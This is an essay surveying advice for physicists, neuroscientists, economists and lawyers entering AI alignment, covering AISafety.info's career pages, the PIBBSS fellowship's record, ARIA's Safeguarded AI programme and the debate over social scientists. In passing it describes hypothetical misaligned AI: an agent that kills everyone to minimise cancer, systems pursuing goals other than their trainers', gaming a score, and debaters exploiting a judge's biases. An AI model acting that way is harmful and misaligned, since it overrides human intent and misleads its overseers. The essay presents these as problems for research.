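# Moving into AI alignment from physics, neuroscience, economics or law: the AISafety.info advice and the debate over which skills transfer

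## What AISafety.info tells people from other fields

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and the term also covers research on that problem. AISafety.info's *What is AI alignment?* introduces it through an imaginary machine that has goals, which are the outcomes it acts to bring about, and beliefs about how the world works. The machine uses its beliefs to predict the result of each possible action, then takes the action whose result best meets its goals. It is aligned with a person to the extent that its goals match that person's. If someone gives a very powerful machine of this kind the goal of minimising cancer cases, the plan that best meets that goal may be to kill everyone, because no one would be left to get cancer.

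Real systems don't have such clearly separate parts. Nearly all of them are built with machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples or earn a high score, rather than writing out rules. To make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, developers first train a neural network (a very large web of simple numerical units) to predict human text, then fine-tune it towards the answers that human raters liked. Nobody writes a list of goals into the network, and the site's editors point out that nobody knows how it works inside. They still call a chatbot mostly aligned with what its developer wanted if it could produce abuse, having learned from abusive text on the internet, but usually doesn't.

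AI governance is work on the laws, policies, company practices and international agreements that shape how AI is built and used. AISafety.info's *AI governance* defines it as both research on policy questions about present and future systems and efforts to inform or influence the companies, nonprofits and governments that make the decisions.

A physicist or lawyer moving into either kind of work brings the facts and theories of their old field, its techniques, and general skills useful in almost any research or policy job. People in AI safety disagree about how much of this remains useful. The site's advice to newcomers is a reasonable place to start examining that disagreement, partly because its pages are not quite consistent with one another.

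### Where the career answers came from

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, started it. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 published answers, with hundreds more in draft. A small team of paid editors had improved and expanded the material in two "distillation fellowships", and volunteer developers had built the site. A more playful copy of the site and a chatbot are both named after its mascot, Stampy.

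The career answers date from May 2023, when the team reported in *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 3* (2023) that it had added a "How can I help?" section. The team added it because AI risk had been in the news, many people wanted to know what they could do, and the services that normally advised them could not keep up. *AISafety.info “How can I help?” FAQ* lists four of these services: AI Safety Support, AI Safety Quest, the course provider AGI Safety Fundamentals, and 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice. The new answers drew mostly on ideas from Linda Linsefors, Severin Seehrich and a contributor who goes by plex.

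The FAQ began as a substitute for a conversation with an adviser. A reader starts at a general question and clicks down a tree of questions towards the answer that fits. The original list had twenty questions, on topics including giving money, coaching researchers and sorting out one's own life first. Only one addresses people already trained in another academic field.

### The entry for social scientists

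That answer is AISafety.info's *How can I use a background in the social sciences to help with AI alignment?* In a preview copy of the site stored in March 2026, it is a few hundred words long and consists mostly of links with one-line descriptions.

The page opens with a scheme from Nora Ammann, the founder of PIBBSS, who sorts alignment research into tinkering with present-day systems, reasoning about idealised agents, and studying "intelligence-in-the-wild", the intelligent behaviour that already exists in nature and society. The editors place the social sciences, biology and philosophy in the third category. They mention only in brackets that such research often still involves mathematics. A sociologist or historian without much mathematical training might miss this fairly important caveat, read the page as an invitation, and find out later that many of the linked projects expect mathematics.

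Four examples follow, all taken from Ammann's post.

Steve Byrnes asks how to align an artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) if its builders copy the principles of the human brain. John Wentworth studies agent-like systems in nature to find a general account of what an agent is.

Andrew Critch works on "multipolar takeoffs", in which many powerful AI systems arise and interact, rather than a single dominant one. His related idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process" is a social or economic process that keeps heading for the same outcome whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps, so replacing one participant with a better-behaved one does not stop it. Sociologists have long argued over how far social structure, rather than individual choice, explains what people do, and Critch's idea is close to the side that emphasizes structure.

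The last example is an analogy with human evolution, used in discussions of "mesa-optimization". The worry is that training may produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its trainers selected for. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced humans, who pursue many other things and often choose not to have children.

These examples give the title little support. Only one of the four comes from social science, and even there the link is that Critch's work "relates to" ideas from sociology. The other three draw on the study of brains, of natural systems in general and of evolution. All four show alignment researchers borrowing ideas from other fields, which is different from people in those fields moving into alignment and doing useful work. Ammann chose the examples to illustrate a research strategy, which they do well enough, and not to list openings for newcomers.

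The AISafety.info entry points readers to PIBBSS, which it describes as a group with a summer research fellowship and some recommended books and videos. The group is now called Principles of Intelligence. According to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026), the fellowship ran in London in summer 2026, and a first winter cohort is planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

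### Five further agendas, and how they stand in 2026

The editors then list five more projects to show what relevant research "with varying amounts of math and computer science" could look like. Some of these examples are now more dated than others.

The Open Agency Architecture, the first of them, was a plan for getting through the period of greatest danger from AI without creating worse risks. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, posted the draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, on 20 December 2022, according to LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* listing. In March 2024 he added a note at the top calling it largely outdated. The work had moved to the British research funder ARIA, where it became the £59 million programme described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple has since stepped back to an advisory role, and the new director is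 Nora Ammann, whose scheme opens the entry.

The programme has also changed direction. Its first plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act in the world only through a checkable "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for dropping much of this plan: AI progress had outrun the original expectations, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for formal verification, meaning machine-checked proof that software does what its specification requires. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

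The programme still has a place for social scientists, and a more definite one than the FAQ entry offers. A safety specification has to set how much risk is acceptable, and somebody has to decide that on behalf of the people who will bear the risk. Ammann wants ways for those people to deliberate over the choice, and bargaining methods for combining their preferences when information about them is incomplete. She names social choice theory, mechanism design (the design of rules that give people the right incentives), economics and psychology as the fields to build on. But the call for proposals on this part has closed, and by May 2026 the programme had committed all the money for the technical area that contains it. The programme ends in late 2027. The FAQ links to a superseded draft, which a political scientist could trace forward to the programme, but there is little left to apply for in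 social science.

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group studies connections between alignment and complex systems theory, the study of how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts. In May 2024, Filan (2024) interviewed the group's co-founder, Jan Kulveit, for *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Kulveit was leading the group's attempt to describe systems of humans and AIs mathematically.

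The other three are harder to place. *Learning Normativity* is a research agenda on how a machine could learn norms, such as those of a language or a moral code, when none of the feedback it gets is perfect. Children learn grammar in a similar way, from adults who make mistakes and can't state the rules. *What Should AI Owe To Us?* proposes basing alignment on contractualism, roughly the idea that the right standards are those that people with different values could reasonably agree to. Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning, or PERLS, is a workshop on the social consequences of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error with rewards. It is unclear whether anyone still pursues these under their own names at the end of 2026, so they are more useful as reading than as places to apply.

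After a page suggesting that a social-science background is a way into alignment research, the entry closes with a "see also" link to a post by Vael Gates, whose title urges social scientists to consider technical research, governance, support roles or community building "instead". The editors add no comment, even though Gates argues that most readers with this background should do something else.

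### What the companion pages add

The entry also leaves out a lot. Its title names only the social sciences. It mentions neuroscience once, in the line on Byrnes, and economics only in the name of the PERLS workshop. It doesn't mention physics or law. The fellowship is the only thing in it that a reader could act on immediately.

Some of this follows from the entry's place in AISafety.info's index of career answers, *How can I build a career in AI alignment?* The index lists it under the theory of how to align an AI, next to the answer on mathematical and philosophical work, and has a separate heading for coordination. An economist who looks up "social sciences" therefore ends up in the theory section, although most people would expect policy.

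AISafety.info's neighbouring answer, *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment?*, fits a physicist better. The October 2024 copy says there is no standard career path, because nobody yet knows what prior knowledge is needed or what a solution would look like. Funding exists but is unreliable. The editors suggest that readers focus on solving the problem and worry less about becoming "a researcher". In practice, that means reading, thinking, writing down ideas (privately or on the forum LessWrong), and then writing clear summaries or critiques of other people's work. A mentor helps, but the editors say readers shouldn't wait for one, since discussion with peers and learning by doing can provide nearly everything a mentor could, with some extra time and a few more dead ends. Leading researchers already get more requests than they can take, and the editors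 think readers are more likely to find a mentor in a local acquaintance who can teach general research skills.

This advice is honest, but it is more useful to someone with savings and a high tolerance for uncertainty than to a postdoc whose contract ends in the spring.

AISafety.info's careers page, in a copy from October 2025, divides the field into alignment research, governance and field-building, which means bringing in people and money. The page recommends alignment research for people who have a quantitative background, enjoy programming, or are good at breaking problems down and testing solutions carefully. It recommends governance for people from political science, law, international relations or economics, and for technical experts in AI or cybersecurity. It suggests field-building for people suited to neither path, and adds that around half the staff of a research organisation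 do something other than research.

The careers page and the social-science entry differ on what a newcomer has to offer. According to the entry, a neuroscientist's valuable contribution is knowledge of the brain. According to the careers page, a research candidate's previous field hardly matters compared with numeracy, programming and careful thinking. The previous field still helps only in governance work.

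AISafety.info recommends nearly the same first steps for the research and governance paths. It advises reading the matching 80,000 Hours career review, which takes about an hour, and then booking calls with AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours. Overload at four services, including these two, led to the FAQ. According to the page, 80,000 Hours does not accept everyone who applies.

AISafety.info has one more page for lawyers and economists, *How can I work on AI policy?* A copy from October 2024 opens with an apologetic note that a fuller answer is on its way, followed by a reading list. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026) is a newer list of 57 resources, including courses, organisations and fellowships. It includes domain expertise among the requirements for a policy career, along with research skills and a network of contacts.

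The table shows how four readers might use all this.

| Reader | Best-fitting page | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist | Conceptual and mathematical work | Read about the problem and write down ideas, privately or on LessWrong |
| Neuroscientist | Social sciences | None spelled out; the nearest thing is the PIBBSS fellowship |
| Economist | Careers, governance path | Read the 80,000 Hours governance review, then book advice calls |
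| Lawyer | Careers, governance path, with the AI policy list | The same review, which is also first on the policy list |

People from one field can fit more than one row. A physicist who likes programming fits the research path on the careers page just as well, as does an economist who works mostly with statistics. The PIBBSS organisers welcome people from physics, neuroscience and economic theory. They do not name law, but they say their list is incomplete.

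For students who have not yet chosen a field, the emphasis is different. In a copy from June 2026, AISafety.info's *What subjects should I study in university to prepare for alignment research?* puts mathematics, computer science and AI first, then lists neuroscience, philosophy, biology, cybersecurity, risk management, safety engineering and economics as fields that have contributed to alignment. It again leaves out physics and law. The editors tell students with a particular talent for another subject that a degree in it can be valuable, and they link to an argument that AI safety needs social scientists. The social-science entry ends with a link to more or less the opposite argument. Whatever the degree, the editors recommend a firm grasp of deep learning, statistics, linear algebra and calculus. They also warn against preparing forever, and suggest starting from the work one wants to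 do and working out what it requires. They add that many of the field's biggest contributions came from people without a traditional academic background.

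## The case for bringing in other disciplines, and the PIBBSS record

The AISafety.info entry opens with Nora Ammann's scheme but leaves out the argument behind it. Ammann starts from the fact that the AI systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them the way a medical researcher tests a drug on patients. She calls this the problem of epistemic access. Researchers need indirect evidence, and the three strategies in her scheme are ways to get it.

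Most of what people call AI safety research is tinkering with current systems in the hope that some of the lessons hold for more advanced ones. Researchers who idealise start from a theory of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory, and work out how an agent that followed it without limit would behave. They don't have to assume that advanced AI will resemble today's, but their theories are hard to test because no such agent could physically exist. Researchers who study intelligence-in-the-wild rely on observation, as those who tinker do, but they observe brains, evolving populations or markets instead of current AI systems.

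Ammann calls the third strategy a bet and thinks researchers make it too rarely, but she does not say it is the best strategy. She compares spreading effort over several strategies to holding a mixed portfolio of investments.

### What the bet assumes

Studying brains or markets tells us about future AI only if natural and artificial intelligence share general features. Ammann explains the idea with an example from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Electricity obeys the same equations whether it comes from a nuclear plant or a windmill, so one theory covers both. She thinks intelligent behaviour is similar, in that much of it depends on how a system's parts are organised rather than what they are made of.

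*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) describes "intelligence realism" as three claims: a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, science can discover that process, and we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Ammann also uses the word "realism", but her argument only requires that systems mostly share their principles, and she expects important differences between them. This weaker claim is easier to defend but less informative. A neuroscientist can't use it to work out which facts about the brain will carry over to a neural network, so someone has to find that out case by case.

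One of her own examples shows what such a case might look like. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Profit is a rough measure of how much value a firm provides, and markets still provide a lot of value even though firms pursue profit very hard. Ammann contrasts this with an imaginary case from the writer Scott Alexander, in which one automated firm sells mining machines to a second, which sells iron back to the first so that it can build more machines. Both firms grow, but neither makes anything that a person wants. If an economist could explain why real markets haven't ended up like this, the explanation might suggest how to stop a trained AI system from pursuing a high score instead of what its designers intended.

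The explanation might not carry over, because it could depend on customers who can refuse to pay, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to them in training a neural network. Ammann thinks researchers can learn as much from where an analogy fails as from the analogy itself. That is fair, but it means almost any outcome can count as a success, so a reader should want to see some analogies that held.

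The founders of PIBBSS, the fellowship built on this bet, listed ways it could fail when they launched it. The first was that fellows would produce shallow analogies that confused people. They pointed to forecasts of AI progress based on comparisons with biology, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked. They also admitted that it is hard to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one before putting in a lot of work.

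Their answer was to bring in people as well as ideas. To use an analogy well, somebody has to know both the other field and alignment in detail, and see where the two stop matching. Steve Byrnes more or less taught himself neuroscience for this purpose, but few alignment researchers have the time. Most specialists in other fields have never heard of alignment problems and have no professional reason to work on them. So PIBBSS pairs a specialist with a mentor from alignment, hoping that the specialist will catch mistakes about brains or markets and the mentor will catch mistakes about AI.

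### How the fellowship works

PIBBSS looks for people who have already done research, usually doctoral students or postdocs, in fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour. For its latest cohort, it asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. Applicants don't need to bring a project. They develop one with the organisers and find a mentor during interviews. In the first year the mentors proposed the projects, on the theory that the people who would use an analogy were the best judges of whether to explore it.

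One of that year's sample projects, suggested by Jan Kulveit, was for an ecologist. Rainforests have plenty of energy and many species, a lot of which feed in fairly simple ways. Places with less energy have fewer species, and several of these seem to rely on more general intelligence to find food. If that pattern is real, it might help predict whether abundant computing power and strong economic incentives will favour many specialised AI services or a few general-purpose agents. Kulveit sensibly proposed checking first whether the pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas.

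Before the project starts, fellows join a reading group on AI risk, which ran for six weeks in 2022. They then work full-time for about three months, with a stipend, talks and at least one retreat. In 2023 the organisers added a closing symposium, which drew about 170 visitors, and began asking every fellow for a written report at the start, middle and end. That year the fellows worked remotely for the first half and together in Prague for the second. Since 2024 the summer programme has run in London.

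The fellowship has kept its old name, while the organisation shortens its new one to PrincInt. PrincInt offered fellows in the summer 2026 cohort $4,000 a month plus housing support. Fellows in the Cape Town cohort get $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. The organisers planned for about 20 fellows there and promised final decisions by mid-September for a November start, so the cohort should now be at work. The organisers count more than 73 alumni since 2022.

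These terms are comfortable for a doctoral student, but for most practising lawyers, or an economist with a mortgage, they mean a serious pay cut with no job guaranteed at the end. PrincInt has also advertised a longer, two-year postdoctoral post with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The research is on the mathematics of interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, and several listed topics, such as renormalisation, will be familiar to physicists.

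### What happened to the first three cohorts

The organisers gave the most detail about 2022, when PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and two from economics. The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 made interesting progress on a promising line of research.

The organisers also believed that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, compared with what would have happened without it. Their main reason was that many of these people had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That is a good reason to think the summer changed what the fellows knew, but a weaker reason to think it changed what they went on to do. Some had taken jobs or changed research direction by the end of the year, but the organisers thought it was largely too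 early to say who would stay.

Ten of the 14 mentors in the first year answered a survey. Eight said that the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those said it was better. This is probably the most useful result from that year because experienced mentors are scarce in alignment, although it leaves out the four mentors who didn't respond.

The organisers admitted that, during the three months, fellows produced little that anyone outside the programme could read. They suspected this was partly because academics wanted to write papers, which take a long time, when a forum post would have got their ideas criticised sooner. They also admitted that they had not taught enough machine learning.

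That second failure was most harmful in prosaic alignment, alignment research that assumes advanced AI will be an extension of current machine learning. About five fellows worked on its foundations, using ideas from cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics (the physics of systems with very many particles). Their results varied more than other fellows' results, and their mentors were less excited by those results. The projects that went well tended strongly to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

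About 11 other fellows, who worked on the general theory of agents, complex systems, or brain-like AI and digital minds, had an easier time, and roughly half of their projects gained momentum. The organisers say this is because a philosopher of decision theory or a complexity scientist already asks much the same questions as an alignment theorist, in much the same words. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning has to build a new vocabulary first, because nobody yet knows in enough detail how evolution and deep learning correspond.

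This is a problem for the case for outside expertise, because knowledge from other fields was hardest to use in prosaic alignment, the work closest to practical proposals for making AI safe. The organisers themselves say that the easier work helps alignment mostly indirectly, by improving foresight about AI behaviour or by feeding into later research. Five projects are too few to prove much, but the people reporting this result had a strong incentive to find the opposite.

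The other gap was in the social sciences. PIBBSS attracted plenty of philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but few people from legal theory, political theory or institutional economics. The organisers called this a missed opportunity. The gap had hardly closed a year later. Most fellows in the 2023 cohort again studied natural systems, although one fellow, Gabriel Weil, was a law professor.

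In other respects 2023 went better. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran that year's programme, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first cohort. Ammann and Nešić were much happier with the output and partly credited the written reports. They listed only one fellow as having submitted no written work. They also thought that more people had moved into AI risk research because of the fellowship, but this time they gave no count, and they offered selected comments from fellows and mentors instead of survey figures.

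Some of the comments are still informative. One fellow tried to bring methods from computational neuroscience into interpretability and concluded that they don't carry over one-to-one and that some may not translate into anything useful. This finding about transfer is more specific than most of the praise.

PIBBSS listed 12 fellows for 2024, again more senior on average than the year before. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again. One mentor placed a fellow's interpretability paper at about the 70th percentile for its field, which is decent for someone new to the subject but far from the breakthroughs that would justify a high-risk bet. The organisers thought fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support after the programme.

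PIBBSS does not appear to have published a retrospective on the 2025 cohort or the 2026 London cohort. The first three cohorts account for 50 of the roughly 73 alumni, so there is no public assessment of how about a third of the alumni did.

### The move towards present-day models

The programme changed over time, partly because its founder was dissatisfied. The fullest discussion of this followed a $25,000 donation from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger training programme, which he explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Ammann, who had by then left the PIBBSS leadership, replied under the post that after two years she had not been "entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because their inventors had no way to check their progress against the real world. She still wanted ambitious theory, but she wanted it to make testable predictions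 about a real system.

In practice the real system is often a language model. Lucas Teixeira, the new research director, argued that current deep learning systems are only stand-ins for the AI that people worry about, but arguably better ones than the alternatives. This is a significant concession, because the case for studying brains and markets was that researchers had no direct access to advanced AI, and that case weakens as current models come to resemble it.

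Ammann wanted machine-learning experiments to make up around 10 to 15 per cent of a cohort, and said she would start to worry above 20 per cent. At least seven of the 12 projects in 2024 were about language models or the training of neural networks. Not all of them were experiments, so the cohort may not have passed her threshold, but the balance had clearly shifted towards machine learning. The organisers seem to have noticed, since their plans for 2025 included a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

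Kidd thought that a move into mainstream interpretability would be a mistake, because the field needs somewhere for "weird ideas" and other programmes already train people for ordinary machine-learning research. A PIBBSS mentor who works on interpretability disagreed in the same discussion. Both have a point. A fellow who learns to run experiments on language models is easier to employ and evaluate. But a neuroscientist who does this could have joined a programme like MATS instead, and the case for PIBBSS in particular was that the neuroscientist knows something about brains that MATS scholars don't.

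The fellowship's length is also a problem. Kidd values PIBBSS because it might produce "connectors", people who link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of research, but says that training one ideally takes 12 to 24 months, and the fellowship lasts only three. PIBBSS began hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024, which helps, but it takes only a handful and chooses mostly people with a proven record.

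In 2025, PIBBSS partly returned to the study of groups and societies by adding a track on cooperative AI, for up to six fellows with expertise in cooperation, collective behaviour or systems of many interacting agents. This track should suit some economists and political scientists better than interpretability does.

### How far to trust these results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who ran the fellowship or took part in it. The organisers chose the fellows from a pool of motivated applicants, and then judged how well they had done. The measures changed every year, from counts of promising projects in 2022 to testimonials in 2023 and mentor scores in 2024, so nobody can draw a trend from them. The later fellows were also more senior, so they would probably have produced better work in any programme.

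Averages can also miss part of the programme's purpose. After the first year, the organisers thought that most of the value had come from researchers gaining a better understanding of AI risk and possible research directions. But they also suspected that a good deal might come from occasional big successes, such as a senior scholar moving into alignment because of the fellowship. Mentor scores are a poor guide to these, since six out of eight mentors can be satisfied in a year that produces nothing important. As examples of success, PIBBSS points to alumni who founded the research organisation Simplex or took safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Kidd names three people, including Weil and Adam Shai, who works on interpretability. Ammann also considers the support for Shai's research a great example of what PIBBSS can do, but she adds that the ideas were already relatively mature when they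 arrived. It is therefore hard to say how much of that success is due to PIBBSS.

Kidd, whose opinion is the closest thing to an outside review, says PIBBSS has a "decent track record" of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. But Kidd admits to not really knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research, and prefers to defer to experts, including those at PIBBSS.

The sums are large enough for the counterfactual question to matter. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS fellowship in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). If all of it went to one cohort of about 20 people, it would come to more than $80,000 each.

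*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an independent analysis by Christopher Clay, estimates that around 80 per cent of alumni from nine AI safety and governance fellowships still work in AI safety. It draws on 647 profiles of participants and alumni. The estimate is encouraging for fellowships in general, but Clay rightly calls it directional. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, with no formal definition of what counts as working in AI safety.

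The 80 per cent is probably too high as well. Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, by Clay's estimate between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who went back to ecology has less reason to mention it. One commenter noticed that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218, and suspected that many of the missing ones had left the field.

Only 31 of the profiles in the dataset belong to PIBBSS fellows, and Clay does not give a separate retention figure for them. Five of the 31 (16 per cent) had already done another AI safety fellowship, compared with 12 per cent across all nine programmes. The difference amounts to only about one person, though one might have expected PIBBSS's share to be lower than average, since it exists to bring in outsiders.

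Even if all of these people stayed in the field, that wouldn't show whether they would have entered it anyway. Clay lists this among the unanswered questions and asks for help with it. PIBBSS is well placed to help because it narrowly rejects some applicants every year. It could find out what they are doing two or three years later and compare them with the fellows it narrowly accepted, which would cost far less than running another cohort.

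## The case that most outside expertise needs retraining

AISafety.info links to both sides of the argument about social scientists but explains neither. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, makes the case for them. It argues that training on human ratings works only as well as the raters do, and that raters will mislead an AI system when they are biased, don't know enough or can't follow the reasoning.

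One possible remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, since people can often check an argument they couldn't have come up with themselves. But a badly biased judge might reward debaters for exploiting those biases, which would make the answers worse. Finding out whether ordinary people judge well enough requires studying people. AI systems in 2019 were nowhere near able to hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that humans play the debaters as well as the judge.

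Their informal trials show why they wanted help. In one trial, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge could not. One debater told the truth, the other lied, and at the end each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent lies that fast. An AI might not find it hard, so the honest player's wins may be weak evidence about AI debates. In another trial, a layperson judged a debate about theoretical computer science and picked the liar after misunderstanding the question.

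Irving and Askell thought that running these experiments would not require a background in machine learning, and that such a background was not enough to design them well. They wanted people from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law. They expected the work to grow, perhaps to tens of thousands of participants and many researchers. OpenAI announced the paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which included an invitation to apply for full-time jobs.

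Nora Ammann hopes that theories of brains and markets will explain something about AI, whereas Irving and Askell mainly wanted skill in designing careful experiments on people. Psychologists who run such experiments have that skill, but many economists, lawyers and anthropologists do not.

### Gates's reply

Vael Gates was close to an ideal candidate for this work, with a doctorate in computational cognitive science and experience running an experiment with thousands of participants and working with computer scientists at Berkeley. Gates had also looked for collaborators through *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*, and had found it surprisingly hard to list good research questions. In July 2022 Gates published the post that AISafety.info links to, a self-described "hot take" on what social scientists who care about AI risk should do.

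Gates mainly complained that people had taken a slogan about a few specialised jobs as an invitation to everyone with a social science degree. Gates estimated that perhaps zero to two of these jobs opened each year. They suited quantitative cognitive scientists or neuroscientists who had a doctorate, could program and already knew some machine learning. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind told Gates that the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on human subjects.

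The readers weren't entirely to blame, since Irving and Askell had listed seven fields and said that no machine learning was needed. Gates's claim about the jobs is better supported, and later evidence is mostly consistent with it. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and three colleagues concede that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body where Voudouris works, has advertised a post titled *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*. It sought someone with significant experience of leading experiments on people and good coding skills, which is very nearly the profile Gates described.

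Irving still makes the argument as a co-author of *AI alignment is a human problem*, in which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, and that researchers have hardly studied how reliable those judgements are. But AI systems can now debate for themselves, so there is less need for people to stand in for them. That probably makes the work harder to enter without technical skills than it looked in 2019.

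For everyone else, Gates strongly favoured technical or theoretical safety research if they could do it, but thought that most social scientists would have to learn new skills first. Some could study the field itself, for example by surveying AI researchers about their forecasts. Gates estimated that perhaps five to 20 excellent people were doing this and doubted that there was room for 30 more. The remaining suggestions were governance and policy, operations (the work of keeping an organisation running), other support jobs such as coaching, and community building, which was Gates's favourite.

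People in most of these jobs wouldn't use their old subject, and Gates didn't regard that as a loss. After four years of neuroscience and five of cognitive science, Gates used little of that knowledge and was confident that this was the right decision. A person's background still mattered as a clue to their interests. Someone who likes studying people may well like policy, even if none of their coursework applies.

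The strongest objections concerned governance. One commenter was studying, as part of a project, how the supply of research talent affects technological progress at leading firms, and thought an economist would answer the question much faster. When questioned, though, the commenter agreed that general skills probably mattered more, and became less keen on people taking doctorates in these subjects for the sake of AI governance. Another, trained in law and computing, had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and found the sociologists on those teams extremely useful. Gates admitted not showing the post to enough governance people before publishing it. The critics seem to be right about governance, at least for the parts of a project that need a specialist.

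### Which fields are exempt

In a footnote, Gates wrote that people from mathematics and physics could be useful in AI safety without any AI background, including physics because it is close to mathematics. Gates listed philosophy and theoretical economics as a "maybe", the latter meaning subjects such as game theory and principal-agent problems, in which one party has to get another to act on its behalf. Gates thought everyone else would have to retrain, though people with a technical background would find it easier.

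The guess about economics has proved fairly accurate. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI calls for this kind of work, on incentives that would lead AI agents with their own strategies towards good outcomes.

The exemption for physicists and mathematicians is limited. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, parts of which date from 2023, people with very strong mathematics can probably do theoretical alignment research, but it offers fewer jobs than experimental work, which requires programming and an understanding of deep learning. Physicists would still have to retrain for experimental work, though they may well be among the quickest to do so, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year.

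Neuroscience is the surprising omission. Gates accepted that brain research had influenced AI, but thought it became much less relevant once deep learning took over. A computational neuroscientist might still be useful for their computing skills. One commenter had talked to about a dozen neuroscientists who hadn't specialised in machine learning, and they had become pretty pessimistic about whether their research would help. Gates's favourite counterexample was interpretability, where researchers have borrowed ways of recording and analysing circuits of neurons.

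Two researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and cognitive science were more hopeful. Their guide for fellow "brain enthusiasts" gives a pessimistic and an optimistic case. The pessimistic case is that alignment is mostly a technical problem, that neuroscience findings come with endless caveats and are unlikely to hold for superhuman minds, and that companies have no reason to make their AI more brain-like. On this view, students should learn to code and pick up some mathematics and deep learning. The optimistic case is that people who know about brains can make easy discoveries because so few have looked. They might use standard brain-data analysis tools on neural networks, or study how easily AI could manipulate people.

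Even in the optimistic case, the guide tells readers to learn basic coding and the field's technical vocabulary. The two cases differ over how much retraining a neuroscientist needs, but both include some.

The guide also includes data on the latest degrees of contributors to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on alignment, ranked by how many posts they had written. Nearly all of the most prolific had studied computer science, physics or mathematics. The main exceptions were three people with other degrees and a few who worked on brain-related topics. The guide warns that some of the backgrounds are probably wrong.

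This may be because the work needs technical training, and people without it tried and got nowhere. Or it may be because the first people to worry about AI came from mathematics and computing, recruited people they knew, and wrote in a style that put others off. Biologists call this a founder effect, when a population's makeup reflects who happened to start it. A ranking of authors can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed or never tried. Posting a lot also doesn't show that someone is right. The first PIBBSS cohort is slightly better evidence, since it included people from many fields, and the fellows who did well in work close to machine learning were mostly those who already knew some. That favours the first explanation for that kind of work, though not for alignment as a whole.

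### What vacancies show in 2026

The criticism Gates liked best came from a reviewer called TJ, who objected that the post confused secure jobs with real demand. TJ argued that the field might need a hundred excellent social scientists even if nobody had the money or imagination to hire them. Gates accepted this and described the post as advice about the jobs available at the time.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026. Research skills were among the main requirements in 43 per cent of them, policy in 24 per cent, software engineering in 21 per cent and law in 1.2 per cent (44 jobs). The author concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract more lawyers.

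That conclusion is too strong, because the board labels jobs by skill and has no label for economics, psychology or neuroscience. A job marked "research" and "policy" might suit an economist or a lawyer, and the count would not show it. The author also points out that organisations fill many posts without advertising them.

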